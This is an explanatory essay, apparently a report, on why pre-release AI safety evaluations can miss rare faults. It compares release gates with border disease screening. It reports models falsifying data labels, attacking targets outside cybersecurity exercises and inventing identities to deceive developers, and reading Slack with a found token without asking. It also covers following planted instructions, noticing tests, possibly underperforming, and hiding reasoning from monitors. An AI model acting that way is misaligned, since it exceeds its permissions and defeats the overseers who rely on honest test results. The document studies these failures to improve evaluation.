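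Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsified labels.

### Searching where failures are likely

Testers can find a rare failure in far fewer trials than random sampling would take if they know which conversations to test. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 concerns a certain topic, and the model fails in one in 1,000 of those, so the overall failure rate is one in 10 million. Testers who draw only on conversations about that topic need about 3,000 trials, instead of 30 million, for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. To forecast the failure rate in real use, they also have to know how common the topic is.

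A pre-release evaluation can detect a failure only if its designers guess the right topic to test. If a model fails only in conversations about inheritance law, three thousand trials on chemistry will not detect the failure.

Evaluators can also learn more from a small test by measuring near-failures. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still comply on the five-hundredth attempt, because its replies vary at random. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) therefore estimates the probability *p* that each test query produces a harmful reply, instead of recording a single refusal. It then uses the ten queries with the highest probabilities to estimate how quickly the extremes grow. Under fairly general statistical conditions, −log(−log *p*) for the worst query rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so forecasters can extend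 the line to larger numbers of queries.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the worst of 100 queries succeeds with probability 10^−4 and the worst of 1,000 with probability 10^−3. The magnitude of the exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it keeps falling by a quarter with every tenfold increase in queries, it reaches 2.25 at 10,000 and about 1.7 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then succeed about 2% of the time, although no query in the test came close to that rate.

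Jones and colleagues tested this forecasting method on Claude models from 2024, mostly with requests for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all test sizes, including tests of only 100 queries, 72% were. The method underestimated the risk, an error that can let a dangerous model through, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

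Even with a tenfold margin of error, a forecast gives a developer much more information than a clean test alone. The method's larger weakness is that it assumes the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt to the model and customers use it in new settings. They also checked the method only up to deployments 1,000 times the size of the test. They expect it to work for larger ones, but confirming that would have required generating millions or billions of queries. The method also cannot extrapolate if every query in the test has a probability too small to measure.

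They also point out that actively searching for prompts that break a model may turn up a failure so contrived that no user would ever trigger it, or may miss a common one because the search covered the wrong kind of input.

### Settings, tools and answer formats

More trials won't help if they all use the wrong set-up. A model that can't run code never receives the error message that would have led it to a working exploit, and a model with little time to reason may fail a problem it could solve with more. Tests of dangerous abilities therefore need the best tools and the most effort, while tests of ordinary behaviour should resemble ordinary use.

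In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that it measures safety at the lowest reasoning setting, which covers the vast majority of use, and capabilities at the highest. This approach is sensible, but it does not show how safely the model behaves for the minority of users who choose the highest setting, and they may have the hardest and riskiest tasks.

Small errors in the set-up can also change a published result. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI announced a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra on the day it launched the model, then changed the figure to 2% a few hours later. It also lowered the previous model's rate from 12.2% to 9.4%. The company told Fortune it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of how the available model performed. Nearly three weeks later, it revised Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the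 test.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a more serious example. The biosecurity organisation tested several variants of the same model with different safeguards. When OpenAI switched off the separate biology classifiers, an early variant rarely refused the requests in SecureBio's benchmark on evading screening. Every variant with the full production safeguards refused them. Someone who tested only the finished product could not have known how weak the model's own refusals were, or how little would stop an attacker who got past the classifiers. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the benchmark.

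The wording of an instruction can affect a model's behavior as much as a safeguard does. The UK's AI Security Institute put GPT-6 Astra into simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). It wrote malicious contributions to open-source software and invented identities to deceive the developers. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, Astra attacked outside targets in two of 500 runs (0.4%). The rate a customer sees may therefore depend on how carefully the customer writes instructions.

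Gringras's *Safety Under Scaffolding*, which first appeared in March 2026, measured such effects on a larger scale. Its main experiment tested six leading models on four benchmarks covering bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and needless refusals. The models answered both directly and through three kinds of scaffold, software that wraps around a model and organises its work. This produced 60,112 scored responses.

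Two of the scaffolds changed the overall safety score by less than one percentage point. The third, map-reduce, splits a task among several copies of the model and combines their answers. It lowered the score by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. This happened because the software usually dropped the answer options when it split up a multiple-choice question, so the copies were answering a different kind of question from the one in the benchmark.

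A separate experiment compared the same questions with and without answer options, in 4,400 evaluations of five models. Without options, the models scored 4.8 points higher on bias and 19.6 points higher on sycophancy. They scored 9.2 points lower on a test of general knowledge, which Gringras included for comparison. On factual questions about AI, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

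These shifts of roughly 5 to 20 points reflect the whole test procedure, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while another model judged the free-form ones. They don't show that a model becomes safer when the options are removed. Even so, if a gate has a fixed pass mark, the same model could pass or fail depending on the choice of procedure, which has nothing to do with the model's risks.

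Testers also cannot apply a standard correction, because on the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras concludes that developers have to test each configuration separately. That would solve the problem in principle, but ten tools that a customer can switch on or off already give 1,024 combinations. The study is limited because it covers none of the tests for catastrophic abilities, and because Gringras built much of the software with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. However, the map-reduce result held up without that model.

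### Noticing a test and acting on it

Even a test with the right tools and wording may mislead if the model recognises it as a test. Bengio and colleagues warned in February 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. In OpenAI's simulation study, GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all traditional tests as tests when asked. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently as a result, and whether it does is much harder to measure.

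OpenAI uses *metagaming* for a model's reasoning about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored, instead of just doing the task. It uses *oversight gaming* when the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. For example, a student who thinks "this will be on the exam" is metagaming, while a student who is polite only when the examiner is in the room is oversight gaming.

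Testers usually measure awareness by having another model read the written reasoning. The figures for OpenAI's recent models vary a great deal with the setting:

| Setting | Model | Runs with explicit awareness of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Original coding sessions by OpenAI staff | several | 0.76% |
| Simulated coding sessions | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Simulated coding sessions | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
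| Apollo's tests, extra-high effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's tests, extra-high effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's tests, maximum effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |

According to the system card's overview, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) infers that without a change of course, future versions will always detect when they are being tested. A comparison of two models can't support so strong a claim, but the table shows a change in the same direction.

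Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, suspects one in a share *a* of test runs, and misbehaves at a rate *r* in the others. Testers will observe a rate of (1 − *a*)*r*. If *a* is 50%, the true rate is twice the observed one, a smaller error than many caused by wording or format. If *a* is 99%, the true rate is 100 times the observed one. It therefore matters a great deal whether the written reasoning reveals most of the model's awareness of being tested or only a little of it.

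A model's written reasoning may reveal less than it used to. GPT-6 Astra writes shorter reasoning than its predecessor and more often writes almost none. It also has more control over what it writes. When users told it to shape its reasoning in some way, such as by avoiding certain words, it complied in 60.9% of medium-length passages. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in only 16.1%, and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. OpenAI cautions in a research post on metagaming that such reasoning may not stay legible. A model that rarely mentions being tested may therefore still be aware of it and have only stopped saying so.

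The evidence on whether test awareness changes behaviour is mixed. In the simulated coding sessions, Astra received 53% fewer serious flags than Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned being tested, the reduction was about 57%. It should have shrunk if awareness explained the improvement, so this is decent evidence that Astra's better score was not merely a response to noticing the test, at least for awareness the model put in writing.

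Apollo drew a more pessimistic conclusion from its own tests. It decided that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, because Astra so often mentioned being tested and Apollo had only three days.

Awareness can also make a model behave worse. An agent that believes it is in a simulation may be careless because it thinks its actions have no real consequences. The AI Security Institute found that Astra often considered whether its cybersecurity challenges were simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks outside targets only when it has correctly worked out that they are fake, the 12% rate is weak evidence of how it would treat real systems. But in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their permitted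 limits. The institute is still investigating how much believing it is in a simulation affects Astra's behavior.

Models may also underperform on purpose in tests of their abilities, which would make a dangerous ability look absent.

More realistic tests can reduce the problem. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.6 Sol to pick the real coding session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing. But realism is hardest for the most dangerous behaviour. Evaluators can't let a model attack a real hospital to see whether it would, and a model that is good at finding flaws in software may detect that a simulated hospital is fake.

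### Faults that arise after the test

A pre-release evaluation, however realistic, can't detect a fault that doesn't exist yet. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and by September 29 it had added an appendix to the system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. Tests of a chatbot that waits for the next message can't show what the model will do when it runs unsupervised for a week.

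A new tool can make a harmless habit harmful. In one of the simulated coding sessions, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra looked through a running service's settings, found a secret token and, without asking, used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat system. In a product without access to such settings, Astra's habit of using whatever it can access would have done no damage, and testers might never have noticed it.

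Customers can also fine-tune some models, which means training them further on their own data. This changes the model itself, so the developer's evaluation results describe a version the customer no longer runs. The same happens when the developer updates the model.

In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue that users, too, change their behaviour in response to a system's output, and that new or unintended uses appear only after release, citing Microsoft's 2016 chatbot Tay. They accept that early tests can find certain kinds of failure but say these tests cannot fully anticipate a complex social and technical environment. Their position paper reports no new measurements, but its argument is consistent with OpenAI's finding that misbehaviour rates often vary more during a model's use than between models.

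Agents that interact develop faults that no single agent has. OpenAI gave its models a chance to find a message board where other agents had supposedly left unauthorised instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. That is an improvement, but the test had only one planted board. A thousand agents working together form almost 500,000 pairs, any of which might exchange something the testers did not think of.

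These faults resemble an infection in its first hours, which even the best test can't detect. No prompt can make a model misuse a tool that nobody has built yet. In both cases, the problem becomes detectable only with time or a later event, after the traveller has left the airport or the model has been released. The comparison fits best when the model already has the tendency and lacks only the opportunity. A fault that comes entirely from a customer's training data is more like an infection caught after arrival.

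### Testing again at every change

A developer can repeat its evaluations whenever it changes the model, as a quarantine officer can take a second swab. Developers already do this to some extent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which covers an update on October 7, includes new rounds of tests for jailbreaks, hallucinations and deception, as well as a test built from cases that users had flagged. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26 and to updated configurations on November 6, and delivered its final report a week later, so even a careful outside test with a retest can fit into three weeks.

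Retesting an updated model means starting the count of clean trials again. A million clean conversations with last month's version support a bound of three failures per million for this month's version only if the update didn't affect the fault, and the test is supposed to find out whether it did. A company that can replay old conversations automatically may be able to run a million new ones for each update, but an outside group with three days of access can't.

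The tests must also change with the product. None of OpenAI's launch tests measured the flattery in GPT-4o, and the AI Security Institute built its cybersecurity scenario only after models had attacked real open-source projects. Repeating an old set of tests on schedule would not have detected either problem.

Developers know when they update a model, but they often don't know when a customer connects it to a new database or when users find a new purpose for it. Testing at fixed intervals would cover some of these cases. If the tests included the new use, they would find a common fault, on average, half an interval after it appeared.

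## Does a passed test make people less careful?

A passed test sometimes makes people less careful, but the effects measured in medical screening are mostly small, and some studies found none. There is much less evidence about AI. Researchers have tested whether labels and certificates change people's trust in a product, but those experiments do not measure whether anyone drops a precaution because a model passed its evaluations.

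False reassurance means taking less care after a negative result than the result justifies. Some relaxation is reasonable, since passing a screen lowers a person's chance of being infected, by half in the earlier example of 100,000 travellers. The mistake is to act as though the chance were zero, or as though today's result still applied next week.

A person who tests negative may take more risks, such as going to a crowded party. A patient may ignore a new symptom because a recent scan was clear. An institution may drop other precautions, such as requiring masks for care home visitors who have tested negative. Researchers have studied these three reactions separately, and evidence for one doesn't establish the others.

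### Taking more risks

In a 1999 meta-analysis by Weinhardt and colleagues, people who tested negative for HIV did not change their condom use any more than untested people did, even though a negative result gave them a reason to relax. The meta-analysis, which Skyscape's *Effects of HIV Counseling and Testing on Sexual Risk Behaviour* summarises, combined 27 studies with 19,597 participants. People who tested positive used condoms more afterwards (effect size 0.65, where 0 means no change), and so did couples in which only one partner had HIV (1.31).

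Sexually transmitted diseases, however, became more common among people who had tested negative, with an effect size of −0.17 (95% confidence interval −0.27 to −0.06). Infections are harder to misreport than condom use, so this result deserves some weight. But infections also became slightly more common among untested people (−0.05, interval −0.09 to −0.01), and the two intervals overlap. People who seek a test may also differ from those who don't.

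Later studies do not suggest much harm either. *HIV voluntary counseling and testing and behavioral risk reduction in developing countries* (2008) combined seven studies and found that people who had counselling and testing were less likely to have unprotected sex (odds ratio 1.69, interval 1.25 to 2.31). This result includes people who tested positive. *Impact of HIV testing and treatment services on risky sexual behaviour* used two South African household surveys with 20,048 participants and found no association between having taken a test and any of three risky behaviours.

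HIV programmes usually combine the test with counselling, which may prevent the reassurance that a result alone would cause. A Norwegian trial of bowel cancer screening is a better guide to the effect of screening alone, because the researchers chose at random whom to offer it to. *Impact of colorectal cancer screening on future lifestyle choices* (Larsen, Grotmol and colleagues, 2007) examines whether there was a "health certificate effect", in which people who have been screened feel less need to live healthily.

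The trial assigned 13,961 people aged 50 to 55 to no screening or to a single examination of the lower bowel, with or without a test for hidden blood in the stool. Participants answered questions about smoking, exercise, weight and diet at the start and three years later. Both groups' habits mostly improved, but the unscreened group's generally improved more, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. Only about half of the participants completed both questionnaires, so differences in who replied could explain part of a small gap.

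Paula Berstad led a longer follow-up, published in the journal *Gut* in 2014. She said in *Bowel Cancer Screening May Have Small Unwanted Lifestyle Effect* that the differences first seen at three years were still there eight years later. She called the effect modest and "without clinical importance" for an individual, but thought it might matter across a whole population. This is probably the best evidence that screening can make people slightly less careful, although the screened participants mostly improved their habits, just by less than the unscreened participants did.

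### After a COVID-19 test

COVID-19 testing is a closer comparison to border screening, since a person who relaxes after a false negative can infect others the same day. *Frequent mandatory COVID-19 testing may increase risky behavior* (Jones Ritten, Thunström and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 1,274 students at two American universities about the autumn of 2020. The University of Wyoming aimed to test undergraduates on campus twice a week, while the University of Idaho tested a small random sample each week. Both required masks at indoor events on campus.

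Students who took more tests reported going to more kinds of risky event, such as indoor gatherings, restaurants and bars. This held within each university and among students who had taken as many tests as their university required. Students who took more tests also believed more strongly that the testing programme reduced their own risk of catching the virus.

That belief was partly right, because a programme that finds and isolates infected students protects the others. The study also can't establish that testing caused the socialising, because a student who spends more time on campus is likely to take more tests and meet more people there. The researchers adjusted for whether students took only online courses, but that is a crude measure of how much time someone spends around others.

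A randomised trial among undergraduates found no such effect. In *Does receiving a SARS-CoV-2 antibody test result change COVID-19 protective behaviors?*, some students got their antibody test result immediately and others got it later. An antibody test looks for signs of past infection, so a positive result is the reassuring one. Students who knew their result, whether positive or negative, reported about as much mask-wearing, distancing, staying home and avoiding social events as those still waiting. They were also no more likely to develop antibodies later.

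The trial has the stronger design, but an antibody result is less of an invitation to go out tonight than a negative swab. Studies of people who had just received a negative swab result found a mixture of reactions:

- *Engagement With Daily Testing Instead of Self-Isolating* interviewed people who had been in contact with a confirmed case. They could leave home for 24 hours after each negative test. Only a small percentage had more close contact than before the testing period, and many had less, because they did not regard the result as conclusive.
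- In a survey about testing a whole population, *Perception of COVID-19 Testing in the Entire Population*, 77.6% of respondents went home after the first round. Another 6.6% met people from outside their household without knowing those people's results. After the last round, the figures were 66.7% and 7.8%.
- Staff at a university testing service told the researchers behind *A Qualitative Evaluation of the Barriers and Enablers for Implementation* that some people celebrated a negative result with hugs and shared drinks, while others wanted everybody to keep away so that they would stay negative.

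None of these three studies shows how the same people would have behaved without a test. The people who tested daily had also chosen to do so and knew they had been exposed, so they may have been unusually cautious.

### The case against worrying

Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau argued in 2020 that there was only poor evidence for risk compensation, in which people respond to a protective measure by taking more risks. They also warned that fear of it could delay useful measures. If officials had withheld tests because people might misuse a negative result, infected people who would have isolated after a positive result would have kept infecting others.

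The researchers who ran the antibody trial cite reviews of bicycle helmets, seat belts, male circumcision and preventive drugs against HIV, and vaccination against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. People had predicted risk compensation in each case, but the reviews found little evidence of it. The worry is also common among the public. In *The social media response to twice-weekly mass asymptomatic testing in England*, some commenters feared that people who were told they were negative would become overconfident. These comments were predictions about other people, so they are weak evidence of how anyone behaved.

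Jones Ritten and colleagues consider the wider literature mixed, but say that risk compensation usually cancels only part of a measure's benefit. The sceptics therefore seem right that extra risk-taking alone is unlikely to make testing do more harm than good. But a negative test doesn't itself protect anyone, unlike a seat belt, which still restrains a driver who speeds. The fewer cases a test catches, the less extra risk-taking is needed to cancel its benefit, so a small increase could be enough for a screen that catches 6% of cases.

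### Ignoring a later symptom

Delaying a doctor's visit because of a clear scan may harm a patient more than eating less fruit. Researchers have little good evidence about how often patients delay for this reason. *False-negative results in screening programmes* (Petticrew, Sowden et al., 2000) reviewed 6,660 abstracts and found 420 papers that might be relevant, most of them with only anecdotal evidence. Eight studies covered the psychological effects of negative results in general. Only one directly measured the effects of a false negative, and it concerned parents of children with Down's syndrome.

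The evidence on delay comes mainly from breast cancer. In one study of 36 women with lumps that could be felt, cancer had more often reached the lymph nodes when a negative mammogram had delayed the biopsy. The study was small and used old records, and the delay may have been the doctor's decision as much as the patient's. Petticrew and colleagues also describe a calculation for a fast-growing tumour that screening misses. In it, a woman who goes to a doctor when she feels the lump survives for 3.5 years, about a year longer than one who trusts the negative result and waits for the next screen. Nobody had tested this calculation against real patients.

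More recent interviews suggest how a passed test could make people less careful. *The contribution of a negative colorectal screening test result to symptom appraisal* covers people who developed bowel cancer after a negative screening test. Participants described the result as an "all clear" or said they had "passed", and they did not question its reliability when the letter came. The interviews included only people who later developed cancer, so they can't establish how common this reaction is or how many people with a negative result went to the doctor promptly.

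Engineers could make a similar mistake with AI. If a coding agent unexpectedly deletes a file, an engineer might dismiss it as a glitch because the model did well in its safety tests. We don't know whether engineers do this, but if testing has missed a rare fault, the first odd incident may be the best chance to find it.

### When a test replaces another precaution

In spring 2021, while social contact was restricted, the German city of Tübingen let people shop and do other activities if they had a negative rapid test. According to *Is large-scale rapid CoV-2 testing a substitute for lockdowns?*, reported cases rose, probably because people had more social contact.

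The researchers give two reasons for the extra contact. The scheme allowed activities that would otherwise have been restricted, and people may have mixed more freely because they and their friends had taken tests. Only the second, mixing beyond what the rules intended, is risk compensation. The researchers inferred it from other studies and could not measure it separately.

The Tübingen case still suggests that replacing a restriction with an imperfect test can increase infections even if everyone follows the rules. It doesn't show that anyone misunderstood the test, because a city may knowingly accept some extra cases in return for open shops.

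Keeping a model in the laboratory likewise prevents public misuse, and passing any release gate is meant to end that protection. The pass gives false reassurance when the developer also drops precautions such as watching how customers use the model or limiting what an agent may delete, which guard against faults the test could not have found.

### Labels and certificates on AI

Several experiments have tested whether a seal of approval makes people trust an AI product. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine investing inherited money through an online bank. One group had an automated adviser with no stated quality check. A second had an automated adviser certified by a reliable agency. A third had an automated adviser with formal verification, a mathematical proof that it took their investment preferences into account.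 The fourth had a certified human adviser.

The certificate and the proof had almost no effect on trust. People with the verified adviser tended to invest more, but the difference was only descriptive. Learning that an investment had succeeded or failed changed trust much more. This is mildly reassuring about certificates, but experience can mislead too, because most users will never have met a rare fault.

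Other results differ. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" did not significantly change their judgements of specific scenarios, but it made the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent. Regulators should probably avoid labels that make a car's software seem benevolent.

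*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) reviews mixed evidence on labels. One study found that they increased trust in AI, and another found no effect. One proposed explanation is that labels increase trust most when people are moderately unsure about a product, and do little when people already trust it or strongly distrust it. If so, a safety certificate would have less effect on trust in a popular chatbot than in an unfamiliar product.

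Warnings have a similar problem. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people used a chatbot that flattered them, with either no label or one of three labels. A label that only identified the chatbot as AI made no detectable difference. Labels that disclosed its sycophancy lowered several measures of trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. With a drop of 0.18, a randomly chosen person who saw the label would report more trust than one who didn't about 45% of the time. The labels had little effect on how much the chatbot's advice influenced people.

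These experiments measured people's opinions of a product, and sometimes what they would do in a hypothetical situation. They did not test whether a company gives an agent wider permissions, or checks its work less often, after reading that the model passed a safety evaluation. The concern that companies do this rests on argument and on the medical evidence.

### Developers, buyers and regulators

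In the clearest AI example in the evidence so far, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o after giving good test results more weight than a warning from expert testers, whose job was to notice such problems. OpenAI's account doesn't establish that the company would have waited if it had run fewer tests. It might have given the testers' impressions little weight anyway.

There is more argument than evidence about whether a passed test makes buyers less careful. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that organisations use AI in high-stakes decisions after little more than static benchmarks, internal demonstrations or short-term testing. They want evaluation to continue while the system is in use, and argue that existing US law on matters such as government procurement already provides the authority for this. If they are right, some buyers rely on thin evidence, but that doesn't show that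 those buyers would have taken other precautions without it.

Outside testing can also reassure people who never learn what the testers found or whether the company fixed it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. For 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response. A response counted only if the company described the fix and explicitly attributed it to the finding, so developers may have fixed many of these problems quietly. But customers cannot assume from the words "independently tested" that a company fixed the problems testers found.

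Since September 2026, leading developers have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a good reason for this. Testing only the final version could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face in July, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A pass at the end can therefore reassure people about a period that no outsider examined. The point about timing is sound, although Apollo has an interest in making it because it is becoming an embedded evaluator.

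Promising evaluators access could also falsely reassure people. Access does not by itself produce evidence, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) points out. Evaluators still have to test something, and somebody has to act on what they find. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo accepts that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if developers give the findings little weight.

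Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies seldom make structured claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. An auditor can check a company's accounts because accounting rules define what the figures mean. Without equivalent rules, an evaluator working inside an AI company might end up lending credibility to the company's own judgement.

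In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to give independent assessors employee-level access. OpenAI signed the first agreements, with four assessors, on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the access Altman pledged.

None of this is a reason to stop testing. Manheim's *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* describes trusting evaluations and ignoring them as two obvious ways to fail. A developer that stopped testing for fear of false reassurance would repeat the mistake that Mantzari and colleagues warned about.

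### Saying what a pass covers

What a test result is called affects what people believe about it. In *'Immunity Passports' for SARS-CoV-2*, researchers described a COVID-19 antibody result to 1,204 people, using the word "immunity" for about half and "antibody" for the rest. The percentages below combine the results for tests, certificates and passports.

| | "Immunity" | "Antibody" |
|---|---|---|
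| Thought the result meant no risk of future infection | 19.1% | 9.8% |
| Put the remaining risk at exactly 0% | 7.0% | 3.0% |
| Intended to wash their hands less | 5.7% | 4.1% |

The word "immunity" roughly doubled the share of people who thought they had no risk. The difference in hand-washing was small enough to be due to chance, so better wording may correct people's beliefs without changing their behavior much. Still, better wording takes little effort. For an AI model, "passed our tests for help with biological weapons" is less likely to mislead than "safe".

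Written warnings about a test's limits are less promising. Petticrew and colleagues recommend giving people full information about what a negative result means, but the bowel cancer patients had received material that told them to watch for symptoms, and some recalled it only after thinking harder. *Communicating the Imperfect Diagnostic Accuracy of COVID-19 Rapid Antigen Self-Tests*, an online experiment, was probably too small to detect an effect of explaining a test's limits. The paper suggests that people might have understood the limits better if they had also learned why the test misses infections.

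An institution does not have to rely on how people interpret a notice. *Sense and sensitivity* argues against using negative results from an insensitive test to exempt people from public health restrictions. Officials can still isolate those who test positive, while everyone else remains under the same restrictions as before. A company that deploys an AI agent can likewise reject models that fail an evaluation and keep its backups, permission limits and human review for those that pass.

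Developers can help by stating a test's result and what the test left out in the same sentence. For the GPT-6 Astra simulation, they might write, "We replayed the last turn of 54,218 coding tasks and our monitor flagged no misbehaviour at the highest level, but we would probably have missed a plan that unfolded over several turns." A customer who reads that has a reason to keep checking what the agent does over a long task.

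## Where does the comparison between travellers and models break down?

Airport staff have a minute or two with each traveller, whereas testers can study a model for weeks and fix some of the problems they find. A release gate is stronger than a border screen in these respects but weaker in others, partly because a model can do harm inside the company that built it before anyone decides whether to release it.

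### Time, copies and repairs

Testers can run thousands of copies of a model at once, ask each the same question, and start again with a fresh copy if something goes wrong. This lets them measure how often the model fails at a task, whereas a nurse screening a traveller gets only one reading.

Testers can also look inside a model. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. Researchers also try to trace a model's answers to its internal calculations, but Bengio and colleagues caution that these methods rely on major simplifications and can mislead. As of February 2026, developers had made little use of these methods in released products, so the advantage of being able to look inside a model is still small.

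Finding one flaw in a model's safeguards can protect every user, whereas stopping one infected traveller leaves the next just as likely to get through. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) reports that British and American government testers found ways to defeat unreleased versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers, and that the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. A company that runs the model on its own servers can deliver such a fix to all its customers at once.

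An airport doctor can't make an infected traveller safe to admit the same afternoon, but a developer can add safeguards to a model instead of withholding it. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 so that it could release the model to everyone.

Treating a model can fail, however, or cause a new fault. Bengio and colleagues describe how people got around safety training by rewording harmful requests in the past tense. They also cite a study in which models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, although their benchmark scores hardly changed. The usual tests may therefore miss faults that treatment introduces.

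### The same fault in every copy

Suppose 100 infected travellers arrive and officers have an independent 50% chance of catching each one. Between 35 and 65 will almost certainly get through. Now suppose a model that will run as a million copies has a fault, and testers have a 50% chance of finding and repairing it. Either every copy will have the fault or none will. On average, half of the risk remains in both cases. A health ministry can prepare for about 50 infected arrivals, but it makes no sense to prepare for the average of half a million faulty copies, because that outcome never happens.

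Products built on the model inherit the fault too. Bengio and colleagues warn that a few models already underpin applications in health care, finance and education, and that even separately developed models may share weaknesses. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) raises the same concern about large numbers of agents built on a few similar models.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) caution against condemning uniformity because of a quick analogy with agriculture. They discuss decisions such as hiring and lending, and doubt that using one algorithm everywhere makes the same people more likely to be shut out everywhere. Safety faults are a different matter, but uniformity has an advantage here too, since a single repair reaches every copy. Whether uniformity helps or harms depends largely on whether the developer finds the fault before an attacker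 does or before it causes an accident.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, anyone can keep a copy. The developer can't recall those copies or make their owners install a repair, so its decision to release the weights has to be right the first time. Health officials can at least try to trace a traveller they wrongly admitted.

### No agreed list and no laboratory test

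An officer screening for Ebola knows which disease to look for and can send a blood sample to a laboratory, but AI testers have no agreed list of faults to look for. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers' safety frameworks differ in the risks they cover, how they define dangerous abilities and what they do when a model has one. Two companies can therefore both report a pass after testing for different things.

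Testers can confirm some faults. If a jailbreak produces instructions that the model should have refused, the safeguard has failed. But testers have no better follow-up test that can clear a model that looks suspicious. Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet provide robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

Confirming a dangerous ability can be dangerous. The most direct test of whether a model helps novices make a biological weapon would be to let novices try. Evaluators use safer substitutes, such as written plans or harmless laboratory tasks, and must judge how much these reveal about the real danger. Without the equivalent of a blood test, developers may release a dangerous model or restrict a harmless one, and may never learn which mistake they made.

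### Models at work before release

Screening travellers at the border is useful because most of the danger is still outside the country. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers often deploy their most advanced systems internally first, so a model may already be in use inside the company by the time it is evaluated for release.

Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online summary of the model's system card. It published the card six weeks later, on April 7, but did not make the model generally available. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's staff estimated an average fourfold gain in productivity from using the model.

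Developers use internal models to write training code, generate training data and test other models. Charnock and colleagues warn that a faulty or compromised model could distort safety research, insert weaknesses into software or corrupt its successor's training data. At the next release gate, developers would then be evaluating a model that the faulty one had helped to build, perhaps using tests it had also helped to write.

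Some developers have an earlier gate for this reason. The Mythos system card describes an alignment assessment carried out before internal use. But in *From Claude Mythos' system card*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter asks whether Anthropic should have included the model in the Risk Report it published on the day internal use began. The company's policy requires a report to cover an internal model only if Anthropic determines that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. The commenter concedes that this may not have been clear on the first day. Outsiders couldn't check because they didn't know about the model.

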